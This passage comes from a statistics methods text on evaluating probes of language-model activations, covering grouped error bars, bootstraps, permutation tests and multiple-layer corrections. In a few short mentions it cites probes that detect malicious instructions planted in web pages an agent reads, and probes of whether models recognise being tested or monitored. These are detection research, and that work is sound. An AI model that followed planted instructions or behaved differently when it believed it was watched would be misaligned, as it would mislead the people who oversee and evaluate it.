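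With dozens of groups, a grouped split is the better way to estimate performance on new groups. It works for any probe and any measure of accuracy. It requires correct group identifiers but no model of the correlations. For a ridge probe, the researcher can also calculate CorrGCV and compare it with the squared error from the grouped split. A difference too large to be noise suggests that the assumed K, or the assumption about label noise, is wrong.

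## Error bars for grouped data

A grouped split prevents leakage but does not make the test rows independent of each other. Suppose a probe correctly labels 70% of 10,000 tokens from 50 new responses. The textbook standard error is too small because it assumes the tokens are independent, and the size of the gap depends on how much the probe's errors cluster within responses.

### The design effect

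Give every test row a score of 1 if the probe labels it correctly and 0 otherwise, so that accuracy is the average score. Let v be the variance of the scores, m the number of rows in each group, and r the intraclass correlation of the scores, which equals the correlation between two rows from the same group. The sum of a group's scores then has a variance of

mv + m(m − 1)rv = mv × [1 + (m − 1)r].

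If the rows were independent, the variance would be mv. Correlation within the group multiplies this by 1 + (m − 1)r, which is called the design effect. The statistician Leslie Kish described it in 1965 for surveys that sample people by neighbourhood. Dividing the number of rows by the design effect gives the effective sample size, much as the autocorrelation formula does for two time series.

Suppose r is 0.3 in the running example. At 70% accuracy, the probe's accuracy then varies between responses with a standard deviation of about 25 points. The design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.3 = 60.7, so the 10,000 tokens give about as precise an estimate as 165 independent ones. The standard error rises from 0.5 to about 3.6 percentage points, and the 95% interval widens from 69–71% to 63–77%. Even an r of 0.01, which would be easy to overlook, triples the variance of the estimate when each response has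 200 tokens.

Adding tokens to each response barely helps. With 50 responses and r = 0.3, the effective sample size can't exceed 50/0.3, or about 167, however long the responses are. Spreading the same 10,000 tokens over 100 responses would raise the effective sample size to 326 and lower the standard error to 2.5 points. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports an extreme case of this limit, in which language models judged each item ten times and, on one benchmark, the ten judgments were equivalent to only an estimated 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

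The r in this formula is the intraclass correlation of the probe's correctness, which can differ from that of the activations. In the toy model of group recognition, it is 0.2 for the activations but about 0.13 for the correctness of a worthless probe on new responses. The gap can be much larger in real data. If a probe's mistakes all fall on punctuation marks, and these make up about the same share of every response, r is close to zero however similar the activations are. If the probe instead misclassifies every token in a few responses and none in the others, r is close to 1. Researchers therefore have to estimate r from each probe's own test results.

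When groups differ in size, the average size gives only an approximate design effect. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the clustered standard error, which needs neither equal groups nor a separate estimate of r:

SE = (1/n) × √(D₁² + D₂² + … + D_G²).

Here n is the number of rows, and D is the sum, over one group's rows, of each row's score minus the overall accuracy. These deviations add up and make D large in magnitude when the rows in a group are right or wrong together, but mostly cancel when the rows are unrelated. If the probe gets each of the 50 responses either entirely right or entirely wrong, the formula gives the same standard error as 50 independent observations.

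### Resampling whole groups

AUROC compares rows with each other instead of averaging over them, so these formulas don't apply to it. The cluster bootstrap works for AUROC and almost any other measure:

1. Train the probe, and save its output for every test row.
2. From the G test groups, draw G groups at random with replacement. Some groups will appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Put together all the rows of the drawn groups, repeating a group's rows as often as the draw includes it.
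4. Calculate the accuracy or AUROC on these rows.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few thousand times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results form a 95% interval.

If only 5 of the 50 responses are wrong, about 0.5% of resamples contain no wrong response. AUROC is undefined for those resamples, so the researcher has to discard them.

The researcher should choose the groups the same way as for a grouped split. For example, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) resamples medical facts and keeps the two opposite versions of each fact together.

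After drawing the groups, the hierarchical bootstrap also draws rows with replacement within each group. Its intervals are wider than the cluster bootstrap's because it counts some of the noise twice. A group's measured accuracy already differs from its true accuracy by chance, since the group has a limited number of rows, and resampling those rows adds similar noise again. The interval is about 22% wider with three rows per group and r = 0.11, but less than 1% wider with 200 rows per group and r = 0.3.

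A researcher comparing two probes should score both on the same resampled groups and form the interval from the difference in their scores. Some responses are hard for both probes, and this shared difficulty cancels out. The relevant r is then the intraclass correlation of the difference, which is often but not always small. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared nine pairs of similarly ranked language models on a benchmark with 14 subjects and about 859 questions per subject. The median r was 0.001, which still gives a design effect of almost 2. Two pairs had design effects of 6.7 and 31.5 because the models differed mainly in particular subjects.

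### Few groups

Both bootstraps assume that the groups in the test set reflect the variety of groups outside it, which is doubtful when the test set has few groups. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) measured the consequences in simulations where each person wrote several texts. The classifier's accuracy averaged 90% but varied between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, which gave an r of about 0.11. Anglin drew 1,000 samples at each sample size, from 5 to 50 people, and counted how often each kind of 95% interval contained the true value.

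With about 30 texts per person, intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true value only about 65% of the time. The cluster bootstrap's coverage never reached 95% and stayed below 90% with fewer than 20 people. With 20 people, coverage was 91.7% for a modified cluster bootstrap and 94.7% for a modified hierarchical bootstrap.

The hierarchical bootstrap probably did well here because two errors offset each other. With 20 groups, the cluster bootstrap's interval is about 9% too narrow, because it slightly underestimates the variance and doesn't account for the uncertainty of estimating that variance from so few groups. The hierarchical bootstrap counts row noise twice, which widens the interval by about 10% when there are 30 texts per person. With 200 tokens per response and r = 0.3, the double counting would add almost nothing, so the hierarchical bootstrap's interval would be about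 as narrow as the cluster bootstrap's.

An adjusted formula, which Anglin recommends for proportions when each person contributes many texts, also reached 94.7% at 20 people. To allow for the small number of groups, the researcher multiplies the effective sample size by (1.96/t)², where t is the 97.5th percentile of the t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. The researcher then calculates the Agresti–Coull interval by adding two correct and two incorrect cases and applying the textbook formula.

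In the running example, the adjustment makes little difference with 50 responses, where the interval runs from about 62% to 77%. With only ten responses (2,000 tokens) and the same 70% accuracy, the interval runs from 50% to 84%, which barely distinguishes the probe from guessing.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found the same problem in real results from GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics benchmark with many variants of each question, generated from a template. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 questions from it, varying the number of templates, and checked how often 95% intervals for a language model's accuracy contained the model's accuracy on the full set.

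| Templates | Questions per template | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Coverage of textbook interval | Coverage of cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.65 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 | 2 | 3.88 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 | 5 | 6.62 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 | 10 | 9.24 | 51% | 85% |

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software repositories, the cluster bootstrap's coverage was 53% when the tasks came from two repositories and 0% when they came from one. With a single group, every resample is identical, so the interval has zero width. *GYROval* (2026) repeats the common rule of thumb that clustered standard errors are reliable only with at least about 50 groups.

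Researchers can estimate r from data outside the test set. Qiu used other questions or earlier models' results, and multiplied the width of the textbook interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98% on the tests with few groups. For a probe, the researcher could estimate r from grouped cross-validation on the training responses, provided the test responses are of the same kind.

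Another option is a Bayesian model that treats each group's accuracy as a random draw from a beta distribution and estimates the distribution's average and spread together. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend Bayesian models for small tests because they found that both ordinary and clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) also recommends a beta model over inserting an effective sample size into a binomial formula, which it describes as only an approximation. With very few groups, however, the result depends heavily on the researcher's prior assumptions about the spread.

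### Scores near 100%

If a probe labels every test row correctly, the textbook standard error is zero. Both bootstrap intervals also have zero width, because every resample scores 100%. The same happens when the AUROC is exactly 1. A perfect score on 50 responses is strong evidence of high accuracy, but it does not prove that the probe never fails.

Anglin's modified bootstraps address this by adding an invented person with one correctly classified text and one misclassified text before resampling, so some resamples score below 100%. This correction improved coverage in the simulations, particularly with very few people.

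Adding an invented response with two tokens widens the interval much less when the real responses are long. Suppose the probe correctly labels all 10,000 tokens in 50 responses of 200 tokens each. The invented response has almost no weight, so the interval runs from 99.97% to 100%. A perfect score leaves no variation from which to estimate r, so a more cautious approach is to count each response as a single observation. An exact binomial interval for 50 successes out of 50 runs from 93% to 100%. This would be too wide if the probe's errors were scattered evenly over responses, but 50 perfect responses can't be used to estimate how its errors cluster.

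### How much grouping has widened error bars

The effect of accounting for grouping on error bars ranges from nothing to a factor of six in studies that calculated them both ways. Miller compared the two for Anthropic's models on DROP and RACE-H, which ask several questions about each text passage, and on MGSM, which poses each mathematics question in ten languages. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) generates industrial maintenance questions from a set of rules, with about 45 questions per rule. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, uses each set of background literature for six comparisons.

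| Test | Group | Rows per group | Width relative to ungrouped error bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DiagnosticIQ* | Rule | 45 | about 6 |
| Miller, DROP | Passage | 16 | 3.05 |
| Miller, MGSM | Question | 10 | 1.88 |
| *What Proves You Wrong* | Literature context | 6 | 1.11–1.27 |
| Miller, RACE-H | Passage | 3 | 1.10 |
| *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* | Person | about 1 (positive cases) | 0.95 |

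Only the last row concerns a probe, the one Yen trained on NQ-Swap and applied to claims from biographies. The 95% interval for its AUROC was 0.866 to 0.939 when the bootstrap resampled people, and 0.863 to 0.940 when it resampled single claims. Grouping made almost no difference because the 67 positive claims came from 63 people, so their design effect is close to 1 whatever the value of r. Negative claims far outnumbered positive ones, so the positives contributed most of the uncertainty.

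Even with one row per group, there can be too few groups to answer the question. For *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) wrote families of four physics problems that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the floor area of a laboratory. They trained a linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to predict whether changing that detail would sharply reduce the model's confidence in the right answer. Each family supplied one averaged activation, and they tested the probe on families absent from its training data.

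The probe's AUROC was 0.760, compared with 0.727 for a simpler predictor that used only the model's uncertainty about its next token. Mishra and colleagues resampled the 135 families and compared both predictors on each resample. The probe's lead of 0.033 had a 95% interval from −0.074 to +0.141, so the data do not show which predictor is better. Interval width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of families, so confirming a lead of that size would take roughly 1,400 families.

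### Dependent units other than texts

The observations in an analysis can also be parts of the network. Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, compared the size of query weights between attention heads that copy information from far back in a text and other heads. LLaMA-2-7B has 1,024 heads in 32 layers, and heads in the same layer receive the same input.

In LLaMA-2-7B, the copying heads had weights 0.47 standard deviations larger. A test that treated all heads as independent gave a p-value of 0.000007, but a stricter test that compared heads only within layers gave 0.43. In two other models, differences of about the same size remained significant under the stricter test (p = 0.0003 and 0.0001), so the size of an effect doesn't determine whether it will stay significant. The stricter test also removes the effect of any tendency for copying heads to be in layers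 with large weights, so the change in LLaMA-2's p-value may reflect that tendency as well as the smaller number of independent units.

Pooling can produce a tiny p-value even when the direction of an effect differs between groups. Suppose a researcher has two measures of how strongly each sentence in a reasoning text influences each later one, and wants to know whether the measures agree. The data consist of 20 responses with 10,000 sentence pairs each. The correlation between the two measures is +0.1 in 11 responses and −0.1 in the other nine.

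If the measures have the same mean and spread in every response, pooling all 200,000 pairs gives a correlation of 0.01 and a p-value of about 0.000008. But a fair coin gives at least 11 heads in 20 tosses 41% of the time. The pooled test counts 110,000 points in favour and 90,000 against, although one or two responses could have reversed the result.

The remedy is to calculate one correlation per response and use the 20 correlations as the data. Their average is still 0.01, but its standard error is 0.023, so the p-value is about 0.67. In the real analysis behind this example, the correlation was positive in 18 of 20 responses. A fair coin would land heads at least 18 times in 20 flips only about once in 5,000 attempts, so 20 responses can be enough to detect a correlation when they agree on its sign.

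### Uncertainty that a test-set bootstrap leaves out

The bootstraps above keep the trained probe fixed and resample only the test groups. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) did this in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, where they trained probes to detect malicious instructions planted in web pages that an agent was reading, and resampled the 20 test trajectories. They note that their intervals exclude uncertainty from training the probe, splitting the data into training and test sets, the attack templates, and the choice of follow-up analyses.

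A probe's AUROC can vary more with the training split than with the test sample. Yen retrained the NQ-Swap probe on 20 different splits of its training data, and the AUROC on the biographies varied with a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.10, depending on the layer and the comparison. The interval from resampling people corresponds to a standard error of about 0.02 and leaves out this variation. Kramár and colleagues' error bars covered variation from retraining but not from the test data.

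To include both sources, the researcher can resample the training groups, retrain the probe, and score it on separately resampled test groups. If the researcher used the data to choose the layer or regularisation strength, they should repeat that choice in each resample. Mishra and colleagues note that their interval for the probe's AUROC does not account for picking the best of 28 layers. The researcher must split the groups into training and test sets before resampling, because otherwise copies of the same group can end up in both sets and cause leakage.

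Repeated splits reuse the same groups, so the spread of scores across them is not a standard error. The five scores from five-fold cross-validation have a similar problem, since any two training sets share three quarters of their groups.

Resampling families does not measure how well the probe would perform on new templates. In the physics study, 71% of the held-out families shared a cluster of similar templates with families in the training data. If the probe's errors cluster by template, resampling families may also understate the uncertainty for familiar templates. Calculating an interval for new templates requires resampling whole templates. Goel and colleagues' 500 arithmetic problems came from 12 templates, so they provide at most 12 independent groups for such an interval.

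## Permutation tests that respect the grouping

Suppose a probe labels 55% of tokens correctly in held-out responses. A permutation test estimates how often the same analysis would do at least this well if the labels were unrelated to the activations. It doesn't need a formula for the standard error, because repeatedly shuffling the labels and rerunning the analysis produces the null distribution. The test is valid only if the shuffle preserves the dependence in the data.

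### Exchangeability

The test has four steps:

1. Train and score the probe with the real labels.
2. Shuffle the labels, keep the activations as they are, and train and score the probe again.
3. Repeat step 2 B times, and count the number k of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels.
4. Calculate p = (1 + k)/(1 + B).

The added ones count the real labels as one of the possible arrangements, so p is never zero.

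When labels and activations are unrelated, the real score is equally likely to have any rank among the shuffled scores, but only if every shuffled dataset was as likely to occur as the real one. Labels that meet this condition are called exchangeable. In the running example of 50 responses, shuffling the labels of individual tokens gives one response both "right" and "wrong" tokens, which could never happen in the real data. Shuffling the labels of whole responses produces datasets that could have occurred.

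### Shuffling single rows

In the toy model with 1,536 equal directions and a random split of tokens, a probe reaches about 99% accuracy on response labels assigned by coin toss. Shuffling the labels of individual tokens gives scores that average 50% with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so 99% looks overwhelmingly significant. Shuffling the labels of whole responses also gives scores of about 99%, so the original result is unremarkable.

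Holding out whole responses removes the leakage, but shuffling labels token by token still makes the null distribution too narrow. In the same model with five-fold cross-validation, an accuracy of 55% is 1.4 standard deviations above chance if the researcher shuffles labels between whole responses, and almost eight if they shuffle them between tokens.

Shuffling the labels of single rows tests whether a probe scores above chance when labels are random. *To See or To Please* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, included such a control. Its probes distinguished activations on full inputs from activations in a "blind" condition, with a best accuracy of at least 99%. The control randomly assigned two labels to 1,000 activations from the full condition, 500 each, and used the same probe and five-fold cross-validation. Accuracy averaged 47.8% to 48.6% in the three models tested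 and never exceeded 53% at any layer.

The control's accuracy of about 50% is good evidence that the procedure does not pass test labels to the probe. But each activation had its own random label, so activations from the same image or question could have received different labels, and the control would have given about 50% with or without such groups. The control was also meant to rule out the possibility that a probe can separate any two sets of inputs, but it used two random halves of one set, which do not differ systematically. And a single random assignment gives only one value from the null distribution, which is not enough for a p-value.

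*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports how misleading a baseline of 0.5 can be. Its probes detect whether a language model has memorised a text, and they scored about 0.5 when the labels were shuffled. A second control, which measures how easily the probe can tell texts apart for reasons other than memorisation, scored about 0.7 on GPT-2 Medium and 0.8 on Mistral-7B. The real probes beat both baselines, but they beat the second by much less.

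Some studies shuffle only the training labels. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this within each training fold. This control cannot reveal group leakage, even if the researcher shuffles whole groups. A probe that recognises a response from the training set will give its test tokens the shuffled label, but it is scored against the real one, so its accuracy still averages 50%. The control can reveal leakage only if a group's training and test rows receive the same new label.

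### Shuffling between groups and within groups

If every group has a single label, the researcher shuffles the labels between groups, as in the control for responses described earlier. If the researcher balanced the real folds by label, each shuffled dataset needs new folds balanced in the same way. Otherwise the shuffled scores can fall below chance for the reasons that affect balanced datasets, making the real score look too good. If wrong responses tend to be longer than right ones, a probe may succeed by detecting length. Exchanging labels only between responses of similar length preserves the relationship between length and label in the null distribution.

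If labels vary within groups, the researcher can shuffle them within each group. Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, paired each of 2,391 questions with three sets of documents: one sufficient to answer it, one insufficient and one contradictory. A logistic regression on the activations identified the type of set with up to 91% accuracy. A suitable permutation test would shuffle each question's three labels, which can be ordered in six ways. Shuffling all 7,173 labels together would give three identical labels to about one question in nine, which the design rules out.

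The two kinds of shuffle test different hypotheses. Suppose a researcher samples ten answers to each question and trains a probe to predict which are correct. A probe that detects only how hard a question is can score above a null distribution made by exchanging whole sets of ten labels between questions. It will not score above one made by shuffling labels within questions, because that shuffle preserves each question's success rate.

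A shuffle can also preserve one kind of dependence and destroy another. Suppose a researcher shuffles labels among activations at the same token position in different texts. The shuffled scores give a fair estimate of how much information about position raises a probe's score on average. But if neighbouring tokens in a text tend to have the same label, the shuffle breaks up these runs of matching labels, and the shuffled scores vary too little for a valid p-value.

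Every repetition has to include each step that uses the labels, such as training the probe and choosing the layer and regularisation strength. Braun (2026) measured the effect of not retraining the probe in *Excess Separability*, which uses probes to test whether a language model saw a benchmark during its training. In simulations with no real difference, a permutation test that retrained the probe gave a false positive 2.0% to 2.5% of the time at the 5% level. A bootstrap that resampled the items but kept the trained probe did so 3.0% to 8.7% of the time.

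Retraining thousands of times takes little compute with ridge regression, because the weight of each training label in a prediction doesn't depend on the labels. If the researcher chooses the folds and penalty without using the labels, they can calculate these weights once and then do a single matrix multiplication for each shuffle. Logistic regression doesn't allow this, so the researcher has to refit the probe for each shuffle.

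### The smallest possible p-value

The number of groups limits how small p can be. Ten groups, five per class, allow 10!/(5! × 5!) = 252 different labellings. Even if the real labelling scores highest, p cannot fall below 1/252, or about 0.004, however many tokens each group has.

The limit is twice as high if the researcher retrains the probe for each labelling. Reversing every label reverses the probe, which leaves its accuracy and AUROC unchanged. When the two classes have equal numbers of groups, the reversed labelling is also one of the 252, so at least one other labelling always ties with the real one.

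| Groups per class | Possible labellings | Smallest p, probe kept fixed | Smallest p, probe retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.014 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

The probe can stay fixed if its training data are independent of the test groups. The researcher then shuffles only the labels of the test groups and compares them with the probe's existing predictions. This doesn't work for cross-validation, where every group serves as both training and test data.

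Unequal classes also reduce the number of possible labellings. With 50 responses, there are about 2.1 million labellings if five are wrong, but only 1,225 if two are wrong. When there are too many labellings to try them all, the smallest possible p-value depends on the number of random shuffles. With 100 shuffles, it is about 0.01.

### Time series

Shuffling the steps of a time series destroys its autocorrelation, just as shuffling tokens destroys the grouping. In *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, Harris compared several alternatives by simulation. Each simulated recording had ten neurons whose firing rates drifted slowly over 200 trials, and an unrelated behavioural variable. The variable was either a label that switched every 50 to 70 trials or a continuous quantity that drifted like the firing rates. A standard significance test for linear regression gave a significant result in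 all 1,000 simulations of each type.

| Method | Main requirement | False positives, switching label | False positives, continuous variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regression test | Independent trials | 100% | 100% |
| Cross-validation, random trials | Independent trials | 100% | 100% |
| Cross-validation, blocks of trials | Unrelated blocks | 54% | 92% |
| Training on earlier blocks only | Unrelated blocks | 1% | 61% |
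| Pseudosession | Experimenter generates the variable at random | about 5% | about 5% |
| Session permutation | Several sessions under the same conditions | about 5% | about 5% |
| Linear shift | One series is stationary | 2.7% | 2.9% |

For cross-validation, a false positive means the neurons predicted held-out trials better than the average of the training trials did. The other rows use a 5% significance level.

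The pseudosession method works when the experimenter generated the labels by a known random process. The researcher runs the same process to produce many alternative label sequences, trains the probe on each, and compares the resulting scores with the score for the real labels. Every alternative has the same autocorrelation as the real labels, and the activations keep theirs. Any measure of association gives a valid test, although a poor one may miss a real relationship. Of the methods Harris compared, only this one can show that the label influenced the recording. For language models, a researcher who randomised the order and length of speakers' turns could generate new schedules in the same way.

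Session permutation is for variables that the experimenter doesn't control, such as an animal's running speed. The researcher measures how well each session's recording predicts that session's behaviour, adds up the results, and repeats this after pairing recordings with behaviour from other sessions. Five sessions allow 120 pairings, and Harris recommends at least five.

The sessions can contain different neurons, but they must be exchangeable. If recordings and behaviour both deteriorate from one session to the next, they will match better within sessions than between them, even if neither affects the other. *Refit the Probe* applies the same idea to language models by swapping complete label sequences between texts.

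The linear shift method can work with a single recording if one of the two series is stationary, meaning that its statistical properties do not depend on when the recording started. For a recording of T steps, the researcher chooses a maximum shift N and takes the middle T − 2N labels. The probe predicts these labels from the activations at the same steps, and then from activations shifted by 1 to N steps in either direction. The result is significant at level α if no more than α(N + 1) alignments, including the unshifted one itself, do at least as well as the unshifted one. With N = 19 and α = 0.05, the unshifted activations have to predict the labels better than all 38 shifted versions.

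This rule is deliberately strict, but in Harris's simulations it still detected a real relationship every time for the switching label and 89% of the time for the continuous variable. It needs long recordings, because a 1% level requires N = 99, which would leave two usable steps out of 200. It is also risky for texts, because openings and endings tend to differ in consistent ways, so the activations and labels may both be non-stationary.

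A circular shift moves the values pushed off one end of a series back to its beginning. This avoids losing data but often creates an artificial jump where the two ends meet. The jump makes shifted activations worse predictors than unshifted ones, even when there is no real relationship. Harris found that circular shifts gave many more false positives than linear shifts.

### When the experiment reacts to the subject

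In many experiments, events depend on the subject's earlier responses, so the researcher can't generate a new sequence of events independently of those responses. Harris and Miller (2023), in *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series*, solve this by redrawing the random events only in ways consistent with everything the subject did and received, before and after each event.

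One example is a task in which a stimulus appears once the subject has not pressed a button for a random interval of 0.5 to 1 second. The next press earns a reward. A subject who cannot see the stimulus can still do well by waiting longer and longer between presses until a reward arrives. To test whether the subject sees the stimulus, the researcher keeps all presses and rewards and redraws each trial's random interval. The new interval must be longer than every earlier gap between presses in that trial and shorter than the final gap, so that the last press, and no earlier one, would still have earned the reward.

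In 1,000 simulations of each strategy, the test gave a false positive 4.8% of the time for a subject who pressed at random and 4.5% of the time for one who waited longer and longer. When the subject could see the stimulus, the test detected this 99.7% of the time. Harris and Miller prove that the test is exact for any sample size and any measure of association if the researcher knows the rules that generated the events.

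Redrawing events based only on the past can produce too many false positives. In a different task, a stimulus affected the chance of a reward, which in turn affected the subject's next choice. When the researchers measured how each stimulus related to the next choice, this method gave a false positive 30.3% of the time, compared with 4.0% for conditional randomisation. This happened because a redrawn stimulus could be inconsistent with the reward the subject then received.

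The same problem could arise with an agent whose environment secretly marks some steps as monitored, if the probability of a mark depends on the agent's earlier actions and the marks affect later results. To test whether activations reveal the marks directly, the researcher would have to redraw the marks consistently with all recorded actions and results.

### The brain-wide map

The choice between these methods depends on how the experimenters generated each variable. Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025), in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, recorded 621,733 neurons in 139 mice performing the same task. An image appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to move it to the centre. For the first 90 trials, the image was equally likely to appear on either side. It then appeared on one side 80% of the time for a block of 20 to 100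 trials, and mostly on the other side in the next block.

A session had 645 trials on average but only about 11 of these blocks, so an analysis that treated trials as independent would greatly overstate the evidence about blocks. The experimenters drew the block lengths at random from a known distribution, which makes the pseudosession method suitable. Each simulated schedule must begin with 90 unbiased trials, as the real schedules did.

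The mice determined their own choices and wheel movements, so there is no known distribution from which to draw alternatives. Session permutation is possible because there are more than 450 sessions, although differences between mice could also create associations. Towards the end of sessions, the mice took longer to start moving the wheel after the image appeared, so wheel movements are not stationary and the linear shift method is less suitable for them. If neural activity also changes consistently over a session, neither series meets the method's stationarity requirement.

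Conditional randomisation fails here for a different reason. A correct choice always earned a reward and a wrong choice never did, so the image's position can be inferred from the choice and the outcome, and every redrawn sequence is identical to the original. Harris and Miller derived a test for a similar task, but rewards in that task were random.

### Random directions

When researchers apply a probe trained on one dataset to another, shuffling the second dataset's labels can show that the probe's scores are related to them, but an arbitrary direction in activation space might do equally well. They can check this by replacing the probe's weight vector with random ones and scoring the same data.

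In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, the NQ-Swap probe separated 108 claims with the restored year from 62 with the altered year. Its AUROC was highest at the last layer, where it reached 0.98. A label permutation test covering 21 layers gave p = 0.0005, the smallest value possible with 2,000 shuffles. But the middle 95% of 1,000 random directions at the last layer had AUROCs from 0.09 to 0.91.

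Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, gives an approximate explanation. If δ is the difference between the average activations of two classes and V is the sum of the variances of all coordinates within a class, a random direction typically has an AUROC of about

Φ(√(|δ|² / 2V)),

after reversal if it scores below 0.5. With 1,536 directions of equal variance and classes that differ by one standard deviation, this is only 0.507. If |δ|² is a fifth of V, it is 0.62. Real classes often differ in many ways at once, such as length, format and topic, which makes δ large. In Noël's data the formula predicted 0.570 on average and the measured value was 0.599, though the formula did not predict which models would score higher.

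Whether the NQ-Swap probe beat random directions depended on how Yen drew the directions. The table gives p-values for the last layer, corrected for testing 21 layers.

| How the random directions were drawn | Contradictory and legitimate claims | Restored and copied years |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely in every direction | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Following the covariance of the NQ-Swap training activations | 0.03 | 0.01 |
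| Following the covariance of the claim activations | 0.19 | 0.15 |

Directions that follow the covariance of the claims tend to be those in which the claims vary most. Part of this variation is probably the difference between the two classes, so these directions separate the classes more easily. This makes the comparison strict, but it isn't obviously wrong, since training a probe may also lead to directions with large variance. Because there is more than one defensible way to choose the directions, a result that holds for only some of them is weak evidence that the probe has found a shared sign of conflict.

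A random-direction test also keeps the claims fixed, so a small p-value means the probe's direction is unusual for these particular claims. The p-value doesn't account for uncertainty from sampling a limited number of people or texts.

### Testing many layers

A researcher who tests 21 layers at the 5% level has a 66% chance of at least one false positive if the layers are independent. Holm's method corrects for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by 21, the next smallest by 20, and so on, then raising any adjusted value that is below the one before it to match. In Yen's comparison of contradictory and legitimate claims with equally distributed random directions, the correction raised the last layer's p-value from 0.001 to 0.03 and layer 18's from 0.046 to 0.93.

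This correction can make significance impossible. Yen also compared the probe with 100 probes trained on shuffled labels, so the smallest possible p-value was about 0.01, or about 0.21 when multiplied by 21. With ten groups and a fixed probe at each layer, the same correction raises the limit from 0.004 to 0.083.

The maximum-statistic method avoids this. For each shuffle, the researcher applies the same shuffled labels at every layer and records only the best score. The p-value is the share of these scores that are at least as high as the best score with the true labels, so with ten groups and fixed probes it can still be as low as 0.004. The method also accounts for the similarity between neighbouring layers, which makes 21 layers equivalent to fewer than 21 independent tests. If chance scores vary more at some layers than at others, the researcher should first standardise each layer's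 scores so that the noisiest layers don't dominate the maximum.

Noël applied this idea to published probes for whether a model can tell that it is being tested. The published score was the largest distance of the AUROC from 0.5 at any layer. The probe's direction was the average difference between two versions of each of 204 questions. Noël chose at random whether to reverse the sign of each question's difference, and repeated this 200 times. This keeps the pairs intact but makes the direction meaningless. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.69. The meaningless directions averaged 0.220 with one prompt format and 0.203 with the other.

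Random directions need similar care. Noël gave random directions at neighbouring layers the same correlation as the real ones, 0.89, but their correlation still fell faster as the distance between layers grew. The random directions therefore had more independent chances of a high score, which raised the baseline.

A significant maximum shows that some layer carries information, but it doesn't reliably identify which one. When Noël resampled the test items, the position of the best layer typically moved across 26% of the network, and in one case across 83%.

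### A baseline with its own uncertainty

Sometimes no way of shuffling the labels makes the two classes exchangeable. To test whether a benchmark was in a model's training data, Braun trains a probe to distinguish the benchmark's items from reference items that the model has not seen. The result is informative only if a person reading the items could not tell the two sets apart. Randomly dividing the items before the model is trained guarantees this, but dividing them by date does not, because topics and vocabulary change over time.

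Braun tries to correct for remaining differences with a baseline. Braun divides unseen reference items into two sets that differ in surface properties of the text, measures how accurately a probe separates them at each layer, and subtracts these accuracies from the benchmark's. Braun then tests whether what remains changes with depth in the expected way. In one set of simulations where surface differences became easier to read in later layers, the correction reduced false positives from 71.7% to 5.0%.

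On real models, the baseline correction was too noisy for the permutation test, which treated it as exact even though it depended on a random division of the reference items. Braun repeated the division for four tests on models deliberately trained on benchmark items. Across these divisions, the correction's standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the permutation null. Including both sources of variation makes the null distribution 1.6 to 1.9 times as wide and raises the p-value of the study's only significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

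The simulations did not reveal this problem because they divided the items by the property that made them differ, whereas researchers working with real text have only an approximate substitute for that property. With the wider null distribution, the test did not detect contamination even in the models known to be contaminated.

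## Holding out whole categories, and what grouping cannot remove

A probe can pass a grouped split and a valid permutation test and still have found something other than the property it was trained to predict. Suppose it was trained to predict the latitude of cities. A split by city may put every row about Lyon in the test set but leave Paris and Marseille in the training set. A probe that detects only whether a city is French can then give Lyon the average latitude of France, which is nearly right. This shortcut fails if the researcher removes all French cities from the training data.

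Splitting by entity tests a probe on new members of categories it was trained on, while holding out a category tests it on one that was absent from training. Goel and colleagues did this by leaving out one type of arithmetic error at a time. The category can also be a decade, a dataset or a prompt template. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones without any instruction in the prompt, then applied them to prompts that ask the model whether the statement is correct. The probes did not transfer consistently, though they transferred better for arithmetic than for factual statements. Grouping by statement within one template could not have revealed this, because the training and test prompts would have had the same format.

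### Places and dates in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran news headlines and the names of places, historical figures and artworks through the Llama-2 models. They trained ridge regressions on the activation at the last token to predict latitude and longitude, or a date. On held-out names, the probes on the largest model had an R² of 0.91 for places around the world and 0.84 for the year a historical figure died. Their ordinary train-test split already kept all works by the same creator on one side, and did the same for New York locations that shared a building complex.

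They worried that the model might store only which country a place is in. Suppose each country has its own direction u of length 1, perpendicular to all the others. A latitude probe could then use the weight vector

w = 46 × u_France + 36 × u_Japan + …,

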